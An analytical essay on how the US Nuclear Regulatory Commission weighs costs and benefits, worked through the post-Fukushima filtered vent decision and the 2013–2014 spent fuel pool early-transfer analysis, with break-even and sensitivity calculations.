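The NRC advises analysts to give considerable weight to a strongly positive or negative net value, but little to one near zero, where a small error could change the sign. The worked example is fairly close if only public health is counted, because a plausible change to one input can reverse the result. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit exceeds the $400,000 cost by $160,000. With the NRC's low VSL of $5.3 million instead of $9.0 million, the conversion factor would be about $3,100 and the benefit about $330,000, which is less than the cost.

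A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. For more important decisions, the NRC has analysts assign a range of probabilities to each uncertain input and calculate a distribution of results. The distribution is more informative than a sensitivity test, but it reflects only the uncertainties that analysts included. The agency expects many regulatory analyses to take about 300 hours, which leaves little time to build new accident models.

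When there is no PRA, an analyst can start from the cost of a safety improvement and calculate how much dose it must avert to justify that cost. In 1992 the NRC considered a rule on industrial gauges that contain radioactive sources, some of which had an air gap large enough for a worker to reach into. It had too little data to estimate how much exposure the rule would prevent. The staff calculated that the rule's benefit would equal its cost if it averted 347 person-rem a year. They assumed that a worker exposed in the gap would spend four hours a year there and receive 2.6 rem. The rule would then have to prevent exposures at about 133 gauges, or roughly 4 percent of the 3,000 in use. The staff thought the rule could easily do this and recommended it.

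In this break-even analysis, the staff only had to judge whether the rule would prevent at least a certain amount of exposure, because they couldn't estimate how much it would prevent. The result still depended on the assumed four hours. If workers spent only one hour a year in the gap, the rule would have had to prevent exposures at about 530 gauges, or 18 percent, to break even.

The benefit also depends on what plants would do without the requirement. If companies have already installed backup equipment voluntarily, a rule requiring it achieves less, unless they would later have removed it. The NRC has analysts calculate the result twice, once assuming that voluntary measures continue and once ignoring them. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the analyst has to judge how likely the measures are to last. Written commitments and low running costs count as evidence that they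 will. The agency does not accept voluntary measures in place of requirements needed for adequate protection.

### Which guidelines are in force

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the latest final edition of the guidelines, Revision 4, in September 2004. It already contained the safety-goal screen, and the 1997 handbook contains the detailed methods.

The staff have been trying to replace both since the 2017 draft of Revision 5. NRC's *Draft Final NUREG/BR-0058, Revision 5* (2018) went to the commissioners in March 2018, and they returned it with instructions in July 2019. In January 2020, Doane, the executive director for operations, asked them to approve a new version (*Draft Final NUREG/BR-0058, Revision 5*, 2020). The commissioners had not approved it when the staff withdrew it in 2024.

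The delay matters mainly for the discount rate. The budget office's 2023 guidance, which the next version was supposed to follow, lowered the standard rate to 2 percent. At that rate, the public health benefit in the worked example would be about $857,000. Now that the 2003 guidance is back, the rates are again 7 and 3 percent.

Under Safford's 2024 memorandum, the staff could issue most of the new guidance after giving the commissioners at least ten working days' notice. But the commissioners wanted to vote on the guidance on qualitative factors, which are benefits and costs without a dollar figure.

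## Benefits without a dollar figure: the filtered vent decision

The NRC's use of qualitative factors became the subject of a serious dispute after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when its staff recommended a safety measure whose quantified benefits equaled about 8 percent of its cost.

The measure was a filter for the vents on 31 boiling-water reactors. These reactors have Mark I or Mark II containments, which use a pool of water to condense steam and keep the pressure down. If cooling fails for long enough, the pressure can still rise until the containment breaks, so operators need a vent to release gas first. At Fukushima, the operators could not get the vents to work in time. The containments failed and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings.

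In March 2012 the NRC ordered the 31 American reactors to install reliable "hardened" vents. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so cost was irrelevant. But the order did not require the vents to have filters or to keep working after the fuel had melted.

### What the staff calculated

In November 2012 the staff gave the commissioners four options, which NRC's *Evaluation of Options* describes:

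- Keep the 2012 order and add nothing.
- Strengthen the vents so that they work after core damage, for about $2 million per reactor.
- Strengthen the vents and add a filter that removes most of the radioactive material from the gas, for about $15 million per reactor.
- Set a performance standard and let each plant meet it in its own way, for example with water sprays, the existing pool or a filter.

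The staff did not price the performance standard, but expected its cost to fall between those of the stronger vent and the filter.

The NRC staff analyzed the filter as an optional improvement, not as part of adequate protection, because evacuation would protect people's health even if a containment failed, and the NRC does not count economic losses when it decides what adequate protection requires. The safety-goal screen can't be used to assess measures like filters, so a committee of senior managers decided instead whether the proposal was substantial enough to go on to the cost comparison, and concluded that it was.

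The staff assumed an accident frequency of 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. In one accident they modeled, the containment failed from overpressure. People within 50 miles received 310,000 person-rem, and the release contaminated 72 square kilometers and caused $850 million in property damage. Averaged over the possible accidents, the expected public dose was 10.2 person-rem a year with the existing vents, 5.9 with stronger vents and 2.0 with filters. A filtered vent would therefore avert 8.2 person-rem a year. With 25 years of operation left and a 3 percent discount rate, the usual benefit formula gives:

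8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 ≈ $290,000

The table adds the other benefits and the costs, per reactor.

| | Stronger vent at $2,000 per person-rem | Stronger vent at $4,000 | Filtered vent at $2,000 | Filtered vent at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dose | $150,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 | $580,000 |
| Worker dose | $11,000 | $22,000 | $19,000 | $38,000 |
| Offsite property | $348,000 | $348,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
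| Onsite property | $268,000 | $268,000 | $430,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $938,000 | $1,339,000 | $1,648,000 |
| Total cost | $2,027,000 | $2,027,000 | $16,127,000 | $16,127,000 |
| Shortfall | $1,250,000 | $1,089,000 | $14,788,000 | $14,479,000 |

The filter's cost includes $1.1 million for maintenance and training, and the benefit would only just have covered that amount even if the filters had been free. Doubling the value of a person-rem closed 2 percent of the gap between benefit and cost, and the current value of $5,200 would have raised the total benefit only to about $1.8 million. Across all 31 reactors, filtered vents would have cost $500 million and prevented about four expected cancer deaths over 25 years.

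The public dose is small partly because the model assumes that people leave and do not return until the projected dose falls below a limit, such as 0.5 rem a year. A stricter limit would reduce the dose further but keep more homes and businesses empty, which would increase the property loss.

The staff also tried a frequency ten times higher, and the stronger vent then passed easily. The filtered vent's costs still exceeded its benefits by $2.7 million at $2,000 per person-rem, but at $4,000 its benefits exceeded its costs by $353,000. The staff later described the higher frequency as enough to make filters marginally cost-effective, which is true only with the higher dollar value.

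These totals make the filter look better than it is because they compare both options with the existing vents. Compared with a stronger vent that has no filter, the filter adds $562,000 in benefits and $14.1 million in costs, or about 4 cents of benefit per dollar of cost. Even at ten times the frequency and $4,000 per person-rem, the filter would add only $7.1 million in benefits, about half its added cost.

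### Why the staff still recommended filters

The staff accepted that the quantified benefits did not justify filters, but recommended them after considering eleven other factors:

- **Defense in depth**, the principle of having several layers of protection in case one fails. An earlier NRC study had estimated that, once the core was damaged, the Mark I containment it examined had about a 75 percent chance of failing.
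- **Uncertainty** about how often severe accidents happen, how much radioactive material the pool would trap, and how large the economic losses would be.
- **Accident management.** Officials would find it easier to order venting if they knew that a filter would catch most of the radioactive material.
- **Hydrogen control**, to prevent explosions like those at Fukushima.
- **External events**, such as earthquakes and floods, which can disable many cooling systems at once.
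- **Accidents at several reactors on one site.** Three cores melted at Fukushima, but the staff's calculation covered only accidents at one reactor.
- **Independence of barriers.** In these designs, losing core cooling also threatens the containment.
- **Emergency planning.** With a smaller release, fewer people might have to evacuate.
- **Consistency between reactor types.**
- **The Commission's 1985 policy on severe accidents.**
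- **International practice.** Most countries with such reactors had installed filters or planned to.

Not all of these factors favored filters. The 1985 policy held that operating plants needed no further action on severe accidents unless significant new safety information emerged, so it best supported keeping the existing vents. Changing only these reactors could also lead the NRC to treat different designs inconsistently. The staff concluded that most of the factors supported better vents and that, combined with the quantitative results, the factors justified filters.

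The list makes the case look stronger than it is, because several items overlap. External events are the most likely cause of accidents at several reactors at once, and the independence of barriers is part of defense in depth. Hydrogen control is mainly a reason to have a vent that works after core damage, with or without a filter, so it does little to justify the extra $14.1 million.

Most of the factors could also be measured in money, at least in principle. External events and multi-reactor accidents are reasons to think that accidents are more frequent or more damaging than the staff assumed. The staff noted that the qualitative factors could be seen as changing either the frequency of accidents or the size of the release, but they had no reliable figures. That is a different problem from having to put a price on something like the breakup of a community.

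### The Commission's votes in 2013 and 2015

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission, had already found that risk did not justify further measures to limit releases from these containments, according to NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter*. In October 2012, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that each plant develop its own filtering strategy, using existing equipment where possible. This was reasonable, since there are alternatives to filters for keeping radioactive material inside the plant, such as flooding the area under the reactor with water.

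Most of the five commissioners did not want to order filters immediately. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group that supported filters, puts the vote at 4–1 in *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*.

Only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, voted for an immediate order. She said she had been influenced by her visit to Fukushima, which included a journey through "deserted villages," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *NRC Votes Upgrades Some Reactor Vents*. The staff's calculation included the market value of abandoned property, but that value doesn't cover everything people lose when they lose their homes and neighbors.

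Kristine Svinicki voted against ordering filters. A year earlier, at an NRC conference, she had explained why she thought the hardened vents did not need them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*.

George Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff supported a filtering strategy but wanted to develop it through rulemaking, which would take longer but leave room for alternatives to a filter. Their position was close to the industry's proposal, although the industry had not asked for a binding standard.

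The Commission approved the stronger vents on March 19, 2013 (NRC, 2013). The NRC also began a rulemaking on cooling melted fuel and retaining radioactive material during venting. The stronger vents had also failed the staff's main cost-benefit test, by $1.25 million per reactor, so the commissioners must have given weight to something besides that result.

The NRC issued the final order in June 2013. In August 2015 the Commission directed the staff to stop the rulemaking (Kearney, 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*). Markey's office (2015) reported that the commissioners had voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment on filters, with Jeff Baran dissenting. The NRC therefore required the reactors to have vents that would work after core damage, but did not require filters on them.

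### Whether unpriced benefits should decide

A month before the 2013 vote, Stenger (2013), a lawyer for the plant operators Exelon, Constellation and Entergy, argued against the staff's reasoning in *Backfitting Analysis for Filtered Vents for Mark I and II BWRs*. Stenger wrote that the NRC had let qualitative factors decide only in "softer" subjects, such as drug testing, emergency planning and security, where it is hard even to estimate how often the problem occurs. But the NRC and industry had calculated the costs and benefits of filters many times, and reviews for license renewal had found that filters were not worth the cost. Stenger argued that the NRC should not use subjective factors to reverse an answer it can calculate.

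He also objected to the calculation. The staff estimated that filters would avert between 34 and 25,000 person-rem across the industry, and the low end is only about 1 person-rem per reactor. Some in the industry expected a filter to cost $30 million to $45 million. The staff had also assumed, without supporting analysis, that installing one would require no extra shutdown time.

The objection about cost is good, but the uncertainty in the dose estimate undermines Stenger's main argument. If the benefit could vary by a factor of more than 700, the NRC's ability to calculate it doesn't show that the calculation should settle the decision.

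The NRC staff defended the use of qualitative factors in August 2014. In *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses*, Satorius (2014), the agency's executive director for operations, wrote that the staff had considered such factors in most of its analyses. The accompanying *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* collects examples since 1998. The agency's backfitting guidelines do not require "a strict quantitative showing" that benefits exceed costs. Under its regulatory analysis guidelines, analysts also should not omit an effect just because they can't quantify it, since they would in practice be valuing it at zero, which is often clearly wrong.

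The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that an accident risk serious enough to justify vents also justifies filters. The NRC requires plants to filter the gases they release in normal operation and in the accidents they are designed to withstand, and the group found it perverse not to require the same in worse accidents. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The stronger vent provides more than half of the filtered vent's quantified benefit for about an eighth of the cost, so the same risk can justify the stronger vent without justifying a filter.

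Stenger had the better case on the filter recommendation. The staff never said how much the eleven factors were worth, so nothing in their reasoning limited how much a filter could cost. They could have cited the same factors and reached the same conclusion if the price had been $45 million. Satorius acknowledged that, because the NRC had no specific guidance on weighing such factors, different staff with the same information might reach different recommendations.

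A better approach is to ask how much the factors would have to be worth to change the result, since ignoring them would also have been a mistake.

### Break-even analysis of the filter

This is break-even analysis, the method the staff had used for industrial gauges in 1992. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends it when important benefits have no dollar figure. An analyst can also use it when a probability is uncertain, which makes it attractive for risks that nobody can estimate well, including some from AI.

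To justify the filtered vent, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth at least $14.8 million per reactor. That amount is easier to judge per accident. At the staff's accident frequency, the filter would have to avert about $42 billion of unpriced harm in each accident. If it saved 100,000 people from permanently losing their homes, the unpriced part of their loss would have to average $420,000 per person, on top of the value of the property.

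The table shows how much each of the staff's main inputs would have to change, with the others held constant, for the filtered vent to break even.

| Input | Staff's main estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency per reactor | 1 in 50,000 years | About 1 in 4,200 years |
| Total loss averted per accident | $3.8 billion | $46 billion |
| Value of a person-rem | $2,000 | About $98,000 |
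| Cost of installing the filtered vent | $15 million | About $200,000 |

At the break-even frequency, a severe accident would happen somewhere among the 31 reactors about every 130 years. That doesn't seem absurd after Fukushima, but it is 12 times as often as the staff's estimate of once every 1,600 years. In license renewal reviews for 82 reactors, including external events raised the estimated accident frequency by an average factor of 3.2. If the staff's estimate reflected mainly internal events, the same correction would raise the filtered vent's benefit to $4.3 million, still far below the $16.1 million needed to break even. The stronger vent's benefit would rise to $2.5 million, more than its $2 million cost. On these figures, the Commission was right to order stronger vents and hold off on requiring filters.

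The best case for filters rests on the large losses in a pessimistic staff simulation, in which the pool and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material. Economic losses reached $33 billion, and a filter averted nearly 4 million person-rem. If every accident were like that and a filter prevented all of the economic loss, the benefit at $2,000 per person-rem would be about $14.9 million, just below the cost of the filter. At $5,200 per person-rem, it would be about $19.4 million, which exceeds the cost. The choice of conversion factor could therefore have decided the outcome, but only if officials treated a pessimistic simulation as the typical accident.

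The staff's paper included a break-even chart for filters costing $15 million to $45 million, and the main estimate fell outside the region where a filter would pay for itself. But the staff did not estimate how far each qualitative factor would move the result. For example, they could have given at least a rough range for the effect of accidents at several reactors and seen how much of the gap between costs and benefits remained.

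Break-even analysis gives commissioners a specific amount to debate, though it doesn't measure what defense in depth is worth. Two commissioners could still disagree about whether the unpriced benefits exceed the $42 billion, but anyone who recommended the filter would have to argue that they do.

### When qualitative factors may count

When the Commission decided the vent case in 2013, it also told the staff to ask for detailed guidance on qualitative factors. Satorius responded by distinguishing four situations:

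| Quantified result | How the staff use qualitative factors |
|---|---|
| Costs only, because no benefit can be quantified | They describe the benefits in words, as in some security rules |
| Benefits exceed costs | The factors strengthen a case that already passes |
| Benefits fall short of costs | The factors support the measure anyway, as with filtered vents |
| Some benefits and costs quantified | The staff list the factors but leave the Commission to weigh them; they are usually minor |

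The dispute is mainly about measures whose quantified benefits fall short of their costs. Satorius would still have let the staff recommend them, but he wanted new guidance with methods such as break-even analysis, under which analysts would explain how much each factor mattered and how it affected the recommendation. He admitted that the judgments would still be subjective, and that a formal procedure might make them look more objective than they were.

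He noted that benefits count for backfits only if they concern health and safety or security. This excludes some of the staff's arguments for filters, including the claim that filters would help the United States keep its stature as a leader in nuclear safety. Foreign practice can still be relevant. In a 1993 policy, the Commission accepted that consistency with international standards might contribute to a substantial increase in safety, but it required the argument to rest on the details of the particular rule.

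By August 2015 the Commission had given its direction on Satorius's paper, and the staff were planning how to carry it out, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The staff then drafted the *Qualitative Factors Assessment Methodology Appendix* for the fifth revision of the regulatory analysis guidelines. Its stated aim is to make regulatory, backfit and environmental analyses clearer and more consistent. The NRC reports that only the Nuclear Energy Institute and one private citizen commented on the draft revision.

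The appendix was part of the revision that the staff withdrew in 2024, so the 2004 guidelines still apply. They allow qualitative factors but don't specify how much weight to give them or which methods to use. They do state that even inexact quantification is better than none if the analyst accounts for the uncertainties. The staff had that instruction in 2012 but still assigned no values to the eleven factors.

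## Rare accidents with very large losses: the spent fuel pool analysis

The Fukushima accident also led the NRC to reconsider how plants store used fuel, which stays hot and radioactive long after it leaves a reactor. Operators keep it under water in a pool for several years, until air alone can cool it, and can then move it to dry casks. In 2013 the NRC staff analyzed whether plants should have to move older fuel out of their crowded pools early. A pool fire could force millions of people from their homes, but the staff estimated that the chance of one was roughly 1 in 200,000 per year for each pool. Moving the fuel had an expected benefit of about $6.6 million per pool and would cost about $49 million.

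### How a pool could catch fire

American pools originally had room for one or two reactor cores' worth of spent fuel, according to the National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks*, a chapter of their 2016 study of lessons from Fukushima. Plant owners expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing, but that never happened on a large scale. They installed denser racks instead, which increased the capacity of some pools about fivefold.

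If a pool lost its water, the fuel's zirconium cladding could overheat, react with steam and burn. The reaction also produces hydrogen, and a crowded pool could produce enough to blow off the building's roof and upper walls. Most of the fuel's cesium-137 could then escape. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and is the main reason people had to stay away from the areas around Chernobyl and Fukushima for so long.

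The pool at Fukushima's Unit 4 held an entire reactor core of recently removed fuel when the tsunami knocked out its cooling. About 600 tons of water leaked into the pool from the neighboring reactor well. Von Hippel and Schoeppner (2016), in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, calculated that without this leak, the water would have boiled down far enough to start a fire around April 8, four weeks after the tsunami. The plant's owner mistakenly believed it had already refilled the pool.

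### What the staff calculated

The staff began with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, whose reactors resemble those at Fukushima. They modeled an earthquake expected once in 60,000 years and gave it a 10 percent chance of making the pool leak. The fuel would be hot enough to burn within three days only during the first two months of the two-year refueling cycle. Assuming operators failed to add or spray enough water, the chance of a release was about 1 in 8 million a year.

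| Average result of a release at Peach Bottom without successful emergency action | Crowded pool | Pool without older fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Cesium-137 released | 8.8 million curies | 0.11 million curies |
| Collective dose within 1,000 miles | 35 million person-rem | 2.7 million person-rem |
| Land evacuated | 9,400 square miles | 170 square miles |
| People displaced | 4.1 million | 81,000 |

At the NRC's current risk coefficient, 35 million person-rem corresponds to about 20,000 expected cancer deaths. The Fukushima accident forced about 88,000 people to leave their homes.

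The staff then extended the analysis to 94 pools nationwide, including four for AP1000 reactors under construction. They added stronger earthquakes and other causes, such as a dropped cask, and made many deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The average release rose to 43 million curies. The table gives the corrected figures from NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) in millions of 2012 dollars per pool, at a 7 percent discount rate. They include only losses within 50 miles, with a person-rem valued at $2,000.

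| Type of reactor | Pools | Averted public dose (person-rem) | Health benefit | Offsite property benefit | Total benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, Mark I and II | 31 | 1,740 | 1.62 | 5.35 | 6.97 | 52 |
| Pressurized-water and Mark III | 49 | 1,630 | 1.38 | 5.08 | 6.46 | 51 |
| AP1000 | 4 | 3,020 | 0.99 | 3.61 | 4.60 | 17 |
| Reactors sharing a pool | 10 | 1,690 | 1.54 | 5.76 | 7.30 | 46 |

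The averted dose is already an expected value over the pool's remaining years. For the Mark I and II pools, it is 1,740 person-rem per pool, or about one expected cancer death. At $2,000 per person-rem, that dose is worth $3.5 million, or $1.62 million after discounting. Most of the cost is for buying and loading casks sooner.

### The safety-goal screen and the vote

Early transfer failed the safety-goal screen, so the staff would normally have stopped before comparing costs and benefits. They estimated that a pool fire would cause no early radiation deaths. The average risk of a fatal cancer within 10 miles of a plant was 1.5 in 100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the safety goal's limit. They did the cost-benefit analysis anyway to give the commissioners more information.

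The screen is a poor test for pool fires. It measures the risk to individuals near the plant, and evacuation keeps their doses low, so an accident can displace millions of people and barely affect the result. Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated that a plant could have a major release every 220 years and still meet the cancer goal. With 61 plant sites, that would allow a major release somewhere in the United States about every four years.

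The staff acknowledged that a pool accident could contaminate more land and cause larger economic losses than the reactor accidents used to set the safety goals. They still concluded that early transfer would improve safety only slightly. Benefits exceeded costs in some of their high estimates, but they held that the safety gain was still too small to justify the expense.

The commissioners agreed 4 to 1 (Dillon 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). On May 23, 2014, Rochelle Bavol, the Commission's acting secretary, told the staff to close the issue and do no further generic studies of a possible requirement. The staff were to tell plants about a cheaper option, surrounding each recently removed fuel assembly with eight cooler ones instead of four. The Commission also asked them to report on the National Academies' study when it was published.

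### The 50-mile limit and the value of a person-rem

The staff repeated the calculation using $4,000 per person-rem and including losses beyond 50 miles. The National Academies calculated that the two changes together raised the average benefit from about 13 percent of the cost to about 80 percent. Readers can work out the effect of each change from the NRC's tables and those two percentages.

| Value per person-rem | Losses counted | Average benefit per pool | Share of the $49 million cost |
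|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Within 50 miles | $6.6 million | 13 percent |
| $4,000 | Within 50 miles | $8.1 million | 16 percent |
| $5,200 (2014 dollars) | Within 50 miles | $8.9 million | 18 percent |
| $2,000 | All distances | $28 million | 56 percent |
| $4,000 | All distances | $39 million | 80 percent |
| $5,200 (2014 dollars) | All distances | $45 million | 91 percent |

The 50-mile limit affected the benefit of early transfer far more than the dollar value of a person-rem did. Removing the limit multiplied the benefit by about four, while keeping it and doubling the dollar value raised the benefit by less than a quarter. Early transfer would break even at about $60,000 per person-rem with the limit and about $5,800 without it.

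For the Mark I and II pools, the 50-mile limit left out 84 percent of the averted dose. In a large release that the staff modeled at Peach Bottom, 84 percent of the people who would have to move also lived more than 50 miles away. There is no good reason to ignore them when deciding whether to prevent the accident. The limit is a reasonable simplification for a release that contaminates only the surrounding counties.

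Removing the distance limit also makes the conversion factor more important, because averted dose rises from about a fifth of the benefit to about 40 percent at $2,000 per person-rem. At a 3 percent discount rate, the cost is about $53 million. With no distance limit, the average benefit at that rate is about $43 million at $2,000 per person-rem and $61 million at $4,000, so it exceeds the cost only at the higher conversion factor.

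Much of the added dose would presumably go to distant people whose individual doses are too low to require evacuation. The evidence for the linear no-threshold model is weaker at doses that low. An analyst who doubted the model in that range could leave out some of the distant dose, but would still have to count the distant property losses.

The National Academies also wrote that early transfer passed the cost-benefit test in the "base case" for shared pools and AP1000 reactors. In the NRC's base results, early transfer fails by a wide margin for both groups, so the Academies were evidently referring to the calculation at $4,000 with no distance limit.

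### Earthquakes, emergency action and terrorism

The frequency of a fire is even less certain than its consequences. For the Mark I and II pools, the staff's base estimate was 5.5 releases per million years. About 90 percent of that came from very strong earthquakes, which the staff assumed would always drain the pool and leave the fuel too hot for air to cool. In their low estimate, they gave the pool a 50 percent chance of leaking and the fuel a 30 percent chance of overheating if it did, which lowered the frequency by four-fifths.

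The highest earthquake estimates would raise the average benefit from $6.6 million to about $46 million, even with the 50-mile limit and $2,000 per person-rem. The lowest would reduce it to about $1.1 million. When the staff varied several inputs together, the benefit for a Mark I or II pool ranged from $0.1 million to $73 million.

Emergency action could eliminate most of the benefit of early transfer. At Peach Bottom, the chance of a release was about 19 times lower when operators managed to add or spray water. The remaining releases caused the same collective dose whether or not the pool was crowded, so early transfer helps mainly when emergency action fails. The release frequencies for the 94 pools are based on emergency action failing, which favors early transfer.

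The staff estimated that emergency action after a moderate leak would fail 15 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the stage of refueling and the power available. If it failed 15 percent of the time in every accident, the $39 million benefit would shrink to about $6 million. But the staff assumed enough workers, working equipment and no simultaneous accident at the reactor. At Fukushima, operators began adding water to the Unit 4 pool with a concrete pump 11 days after the earthquake. The Peach Bottom study excluded accidents in which the water slowly boils away, because the staff did not believe that a plant could remain out of control for more than three days.

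The staff left terrorism out of the analysis, saying that existing security rules already dealt with it effectively. The National Academies objected that the staff had provided no technical analysis to support this and had treated accidents differently. Every plant must be able to cool its pool in an emergency, but the staff still allowed for the possibility that this cooling would fail in an accident. Attackers could also choose a time when the fuel is hottest, whereas an earthquake happens at a random point in the refueling cycle.

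If a fire caused by terrorists led to the same losses as an accident, early transfer would break even at about one such fire every 400 years across the 94 pools, using the 50-mile limit and $2,000 per person-rem. With no distance limit and $4,000 per person-rem, it would break even at about one every 10,000 years, and nobody can show that the real frequency is lower than that. Leaving out terrorism therefore matters much more without the 50-mile limit, and could matter more than the conversion factor.

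### Returning to contaminated land

The staff also had to assume how contaminated an area could be before people had to leave, and how soon they could return. The base case used a limit of 4 rem over five years. A stricter limit of 0.5 rem a year reduced the averted dose for a Mark I or II pool from 1,740 to 770 person-rem and the health benefit by $0.9 million, because more people would leave before receiving a dose. But the property loss would rise, because more homes and businesses would stand empty. An analyst who looked only at person-rem would conclude that the stricter limit makes a pool fire less serious.

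Von Hippel and Schoeppner found a more important assumption in the computer output for Peach Bottom. The EPA recommends moving people if someone outdoors all the time would receive more than 2 rem in the first year. The staff reduced the projected dose to allow for time spent indoors, so people would leave only if the outdoor dose exceeded about 11 rem. Von Hippel and Schoeppner suspected that the staff had made a similar adjustment in the analysis of all 94 pools, though the NRC had not answered their questions when the article went to press. They calculated that the evacuated area would be about three times larger without the adjustment.

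They tested the NRC's estimates by simulating a 43-million-curie release from Peach Bottom on the first day of each month of 2015, using a weather model that follows real winds and rainfall. For an evacuation threshold close to the EPA's first-year limit, the affected area averaged 2.5 times the NRC's figure and the displaced population averaged 4.5 times. The population gap partly reflects the choice of plant, because more people live near Peach Bottom than near most plants. The displaced population was 1.7 times the high end of the NRC's range.

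The staff had also assumed that cleanup crews could reduce contamination by a factor of up to 15 within a year, and that nearly everyone would then go home. In Japan, cleanup took much longer. *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* (von Hippel and Schoeppner, 2017) assumes that cleanup would take at least four years, includes losses beyond 50 miles, and uses the evacuation threshold applied after Chernobyl and Fukushima. With these changes, early transfer would reduce the losses from a fire by about $2 trillion.

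The NRC's comparable figure was $125 billion, according to *the fire next time* (2017), an editorial in Science & Global Security, which published the article. That seems low even by earlier standards. Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel had estimated average losses of $100 billion from a release of only 3.5 million curies in *Damages from a Major Release of 137Cs into the Atmosphere* (2004).

Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) wrote in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, published in *Science*, that the NRC's screening process did not adequately account for land contamination. They called for an end to dense packing in 90 pools. Von Hippel later said that the evacuation threshold and the cleanup time together had raised the estimated losses about threefold. That is a smaller effect than the 50-mile limit had, but a larger one than the conversion factor had.

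### The reply from the NRC and industry

The NRC did not change its position. *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don't Believe Skeptics*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes NRC spokesman Scott Burnell as saying that the staff followed methods the Commission had approved and reached their conclusions about safety before considering costs. In an August 2016 response to the National Academies, the staff maintained that plants were storing spent fuel safely and pointed to new cooling strategies introduced after 2001. Neither response gives a reason for excluding losses beyond 50 miles.

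The better defense is that the staff's frequencies were too high. ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 1* reported that Heacock, an industry speaker at a January 2014 briefing, praised the staff for using "multiple layers of conservatism." The American Nuclear Society's *Spent fuel pool fire risk goes to zero* emphasizes the Peach Bottom result, a release about once in 10 million years or less often. The base frequency for pools of that type is about 45 times that. If the lower frequency applied to every pool, the $39 million benefit would fall below $1 million, and even a $2 trillion loss would not justify early transfer. But the Peach Bottom study covered only one range of earthquakes, so its frequency is too low to represent all causes of fire.

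The industry's cost estimate was less helpful to its case. At the same briefing, Christine King of the Electric Power Research Institute put the total cost at $3.5 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion in the NRC's analysis. Her estimate works out to $37 million for each of the 94 pools, slightly less than the benefit at $4,000 per person-rem with no distance limit.

Von Hippel and Schoeppner suggested that political pressure from the industry had biased the NRC toward inaction. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence of errors in the NRC's analysis. The NRC staff published the sensitivity cases that made early transfer look worthwhile, which suggests the agency was not trying to hide them.

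### Losses that the person-rem leaves out

The conversion factor covers only cancer deaths, and since 1995 analysts have estimated property losses separately. In a pool fire, many of the most serious losses come from keeping people away from the radiation, so they don't appear in the person-rem total, though the property estimate includes some of them.

| Loss | In the person-rem value? | In the property estimate? |
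|---|---|---|
| Fatal cancers | Yes | No |
| Contaminated homes, farmland and businesses | No | Yes, but only within 50 miles in the base case |
| Years of displacement | No | Partly, because the staff assumed a quick return |
| Lost communities and mental distress | No | No |
| Shutdown of undamaged plants elsewhere | No | No |
| Lost tourism and food sales outside the evacuated area | No | Included in the NRC's method, but missing here according to von Hippel and Schoeppner |

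With no distance limit, the NRC's estimated property loss averaged about $76,000 per displaced person. Japan had approved compensation equal to $650,000 for each person forced to leave, but only about $290,000 of that went directly to them. The rest went to businesses and to people who left voluntarily.

Japan also paid temporarily displaced people about $1,000 a month for mental anguish. At that rate, the 3.5 million people an average American pool fire would displace would receive about $42 billion a year. A study of Ukraine two decades after Chernobyl estimated the lost well-being among people exposed to radiation at $5 billion to $15 billion a year. The National Academies reported conflict within families over the risks of radiation, and between evacuees and the communities that took them in.

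The difference is just as large for shutdowns. The staff assumed that only the damaged plant would close and that replacing its power for seven years would cost $16 million. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors, and its utilities spent about $144 billion on fossil fuel to replace the lost power between 2011 and 2015. The staff's estimate includes nothing for a national shutdown, which a pool fire in the United States might or might not cause.

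### A modest expected value from a very large loss

The average loss from a pool fire, at $4,000 per person-rem with no distance limit, was $701 billion, more than four times the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina. The corresponding benefit of $39 million per pool is about 18,000 times smaller because the staff multiplied the loss by the small chance of a fire during the pool's remaining life and then discounted it. On the same basis, the loss would have to be about $880 billion to justify the cost. The NRC's loss estimate of $125 billion is well below that and the critics' estimate of $2 trillion is more than double it, but changing the fire frequency within the staff's own range could reverse either result.

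As with reactor accidents, there is too little experience to establish how often spent fuel pool fires happen. At the staff's base estimate, a fire would happen at one of the 94 pools about once in 2,500 years, so decades without one can't show whether the true frequency is ten times higher or lower. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that claims about catastrophic reactor accidents rest on different foundations from most engineering knowledge. The same problem applies to spent fuel pools, because engineers can test a pump thousands of times but can't observe thousands of pools in earthquakes strong enough to break them.

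Expected value also makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent small loss. A hazard that costs $39 million every year has about the same expected loss as one with a 1-in-18,000 chance each year of costing $701 billion. A company could budget for the frequent loss and check its estimate against a few years of records. The rare loss would displace millions of people at once, and an error in its estimated probability might go unnoticed until the loss occurred.

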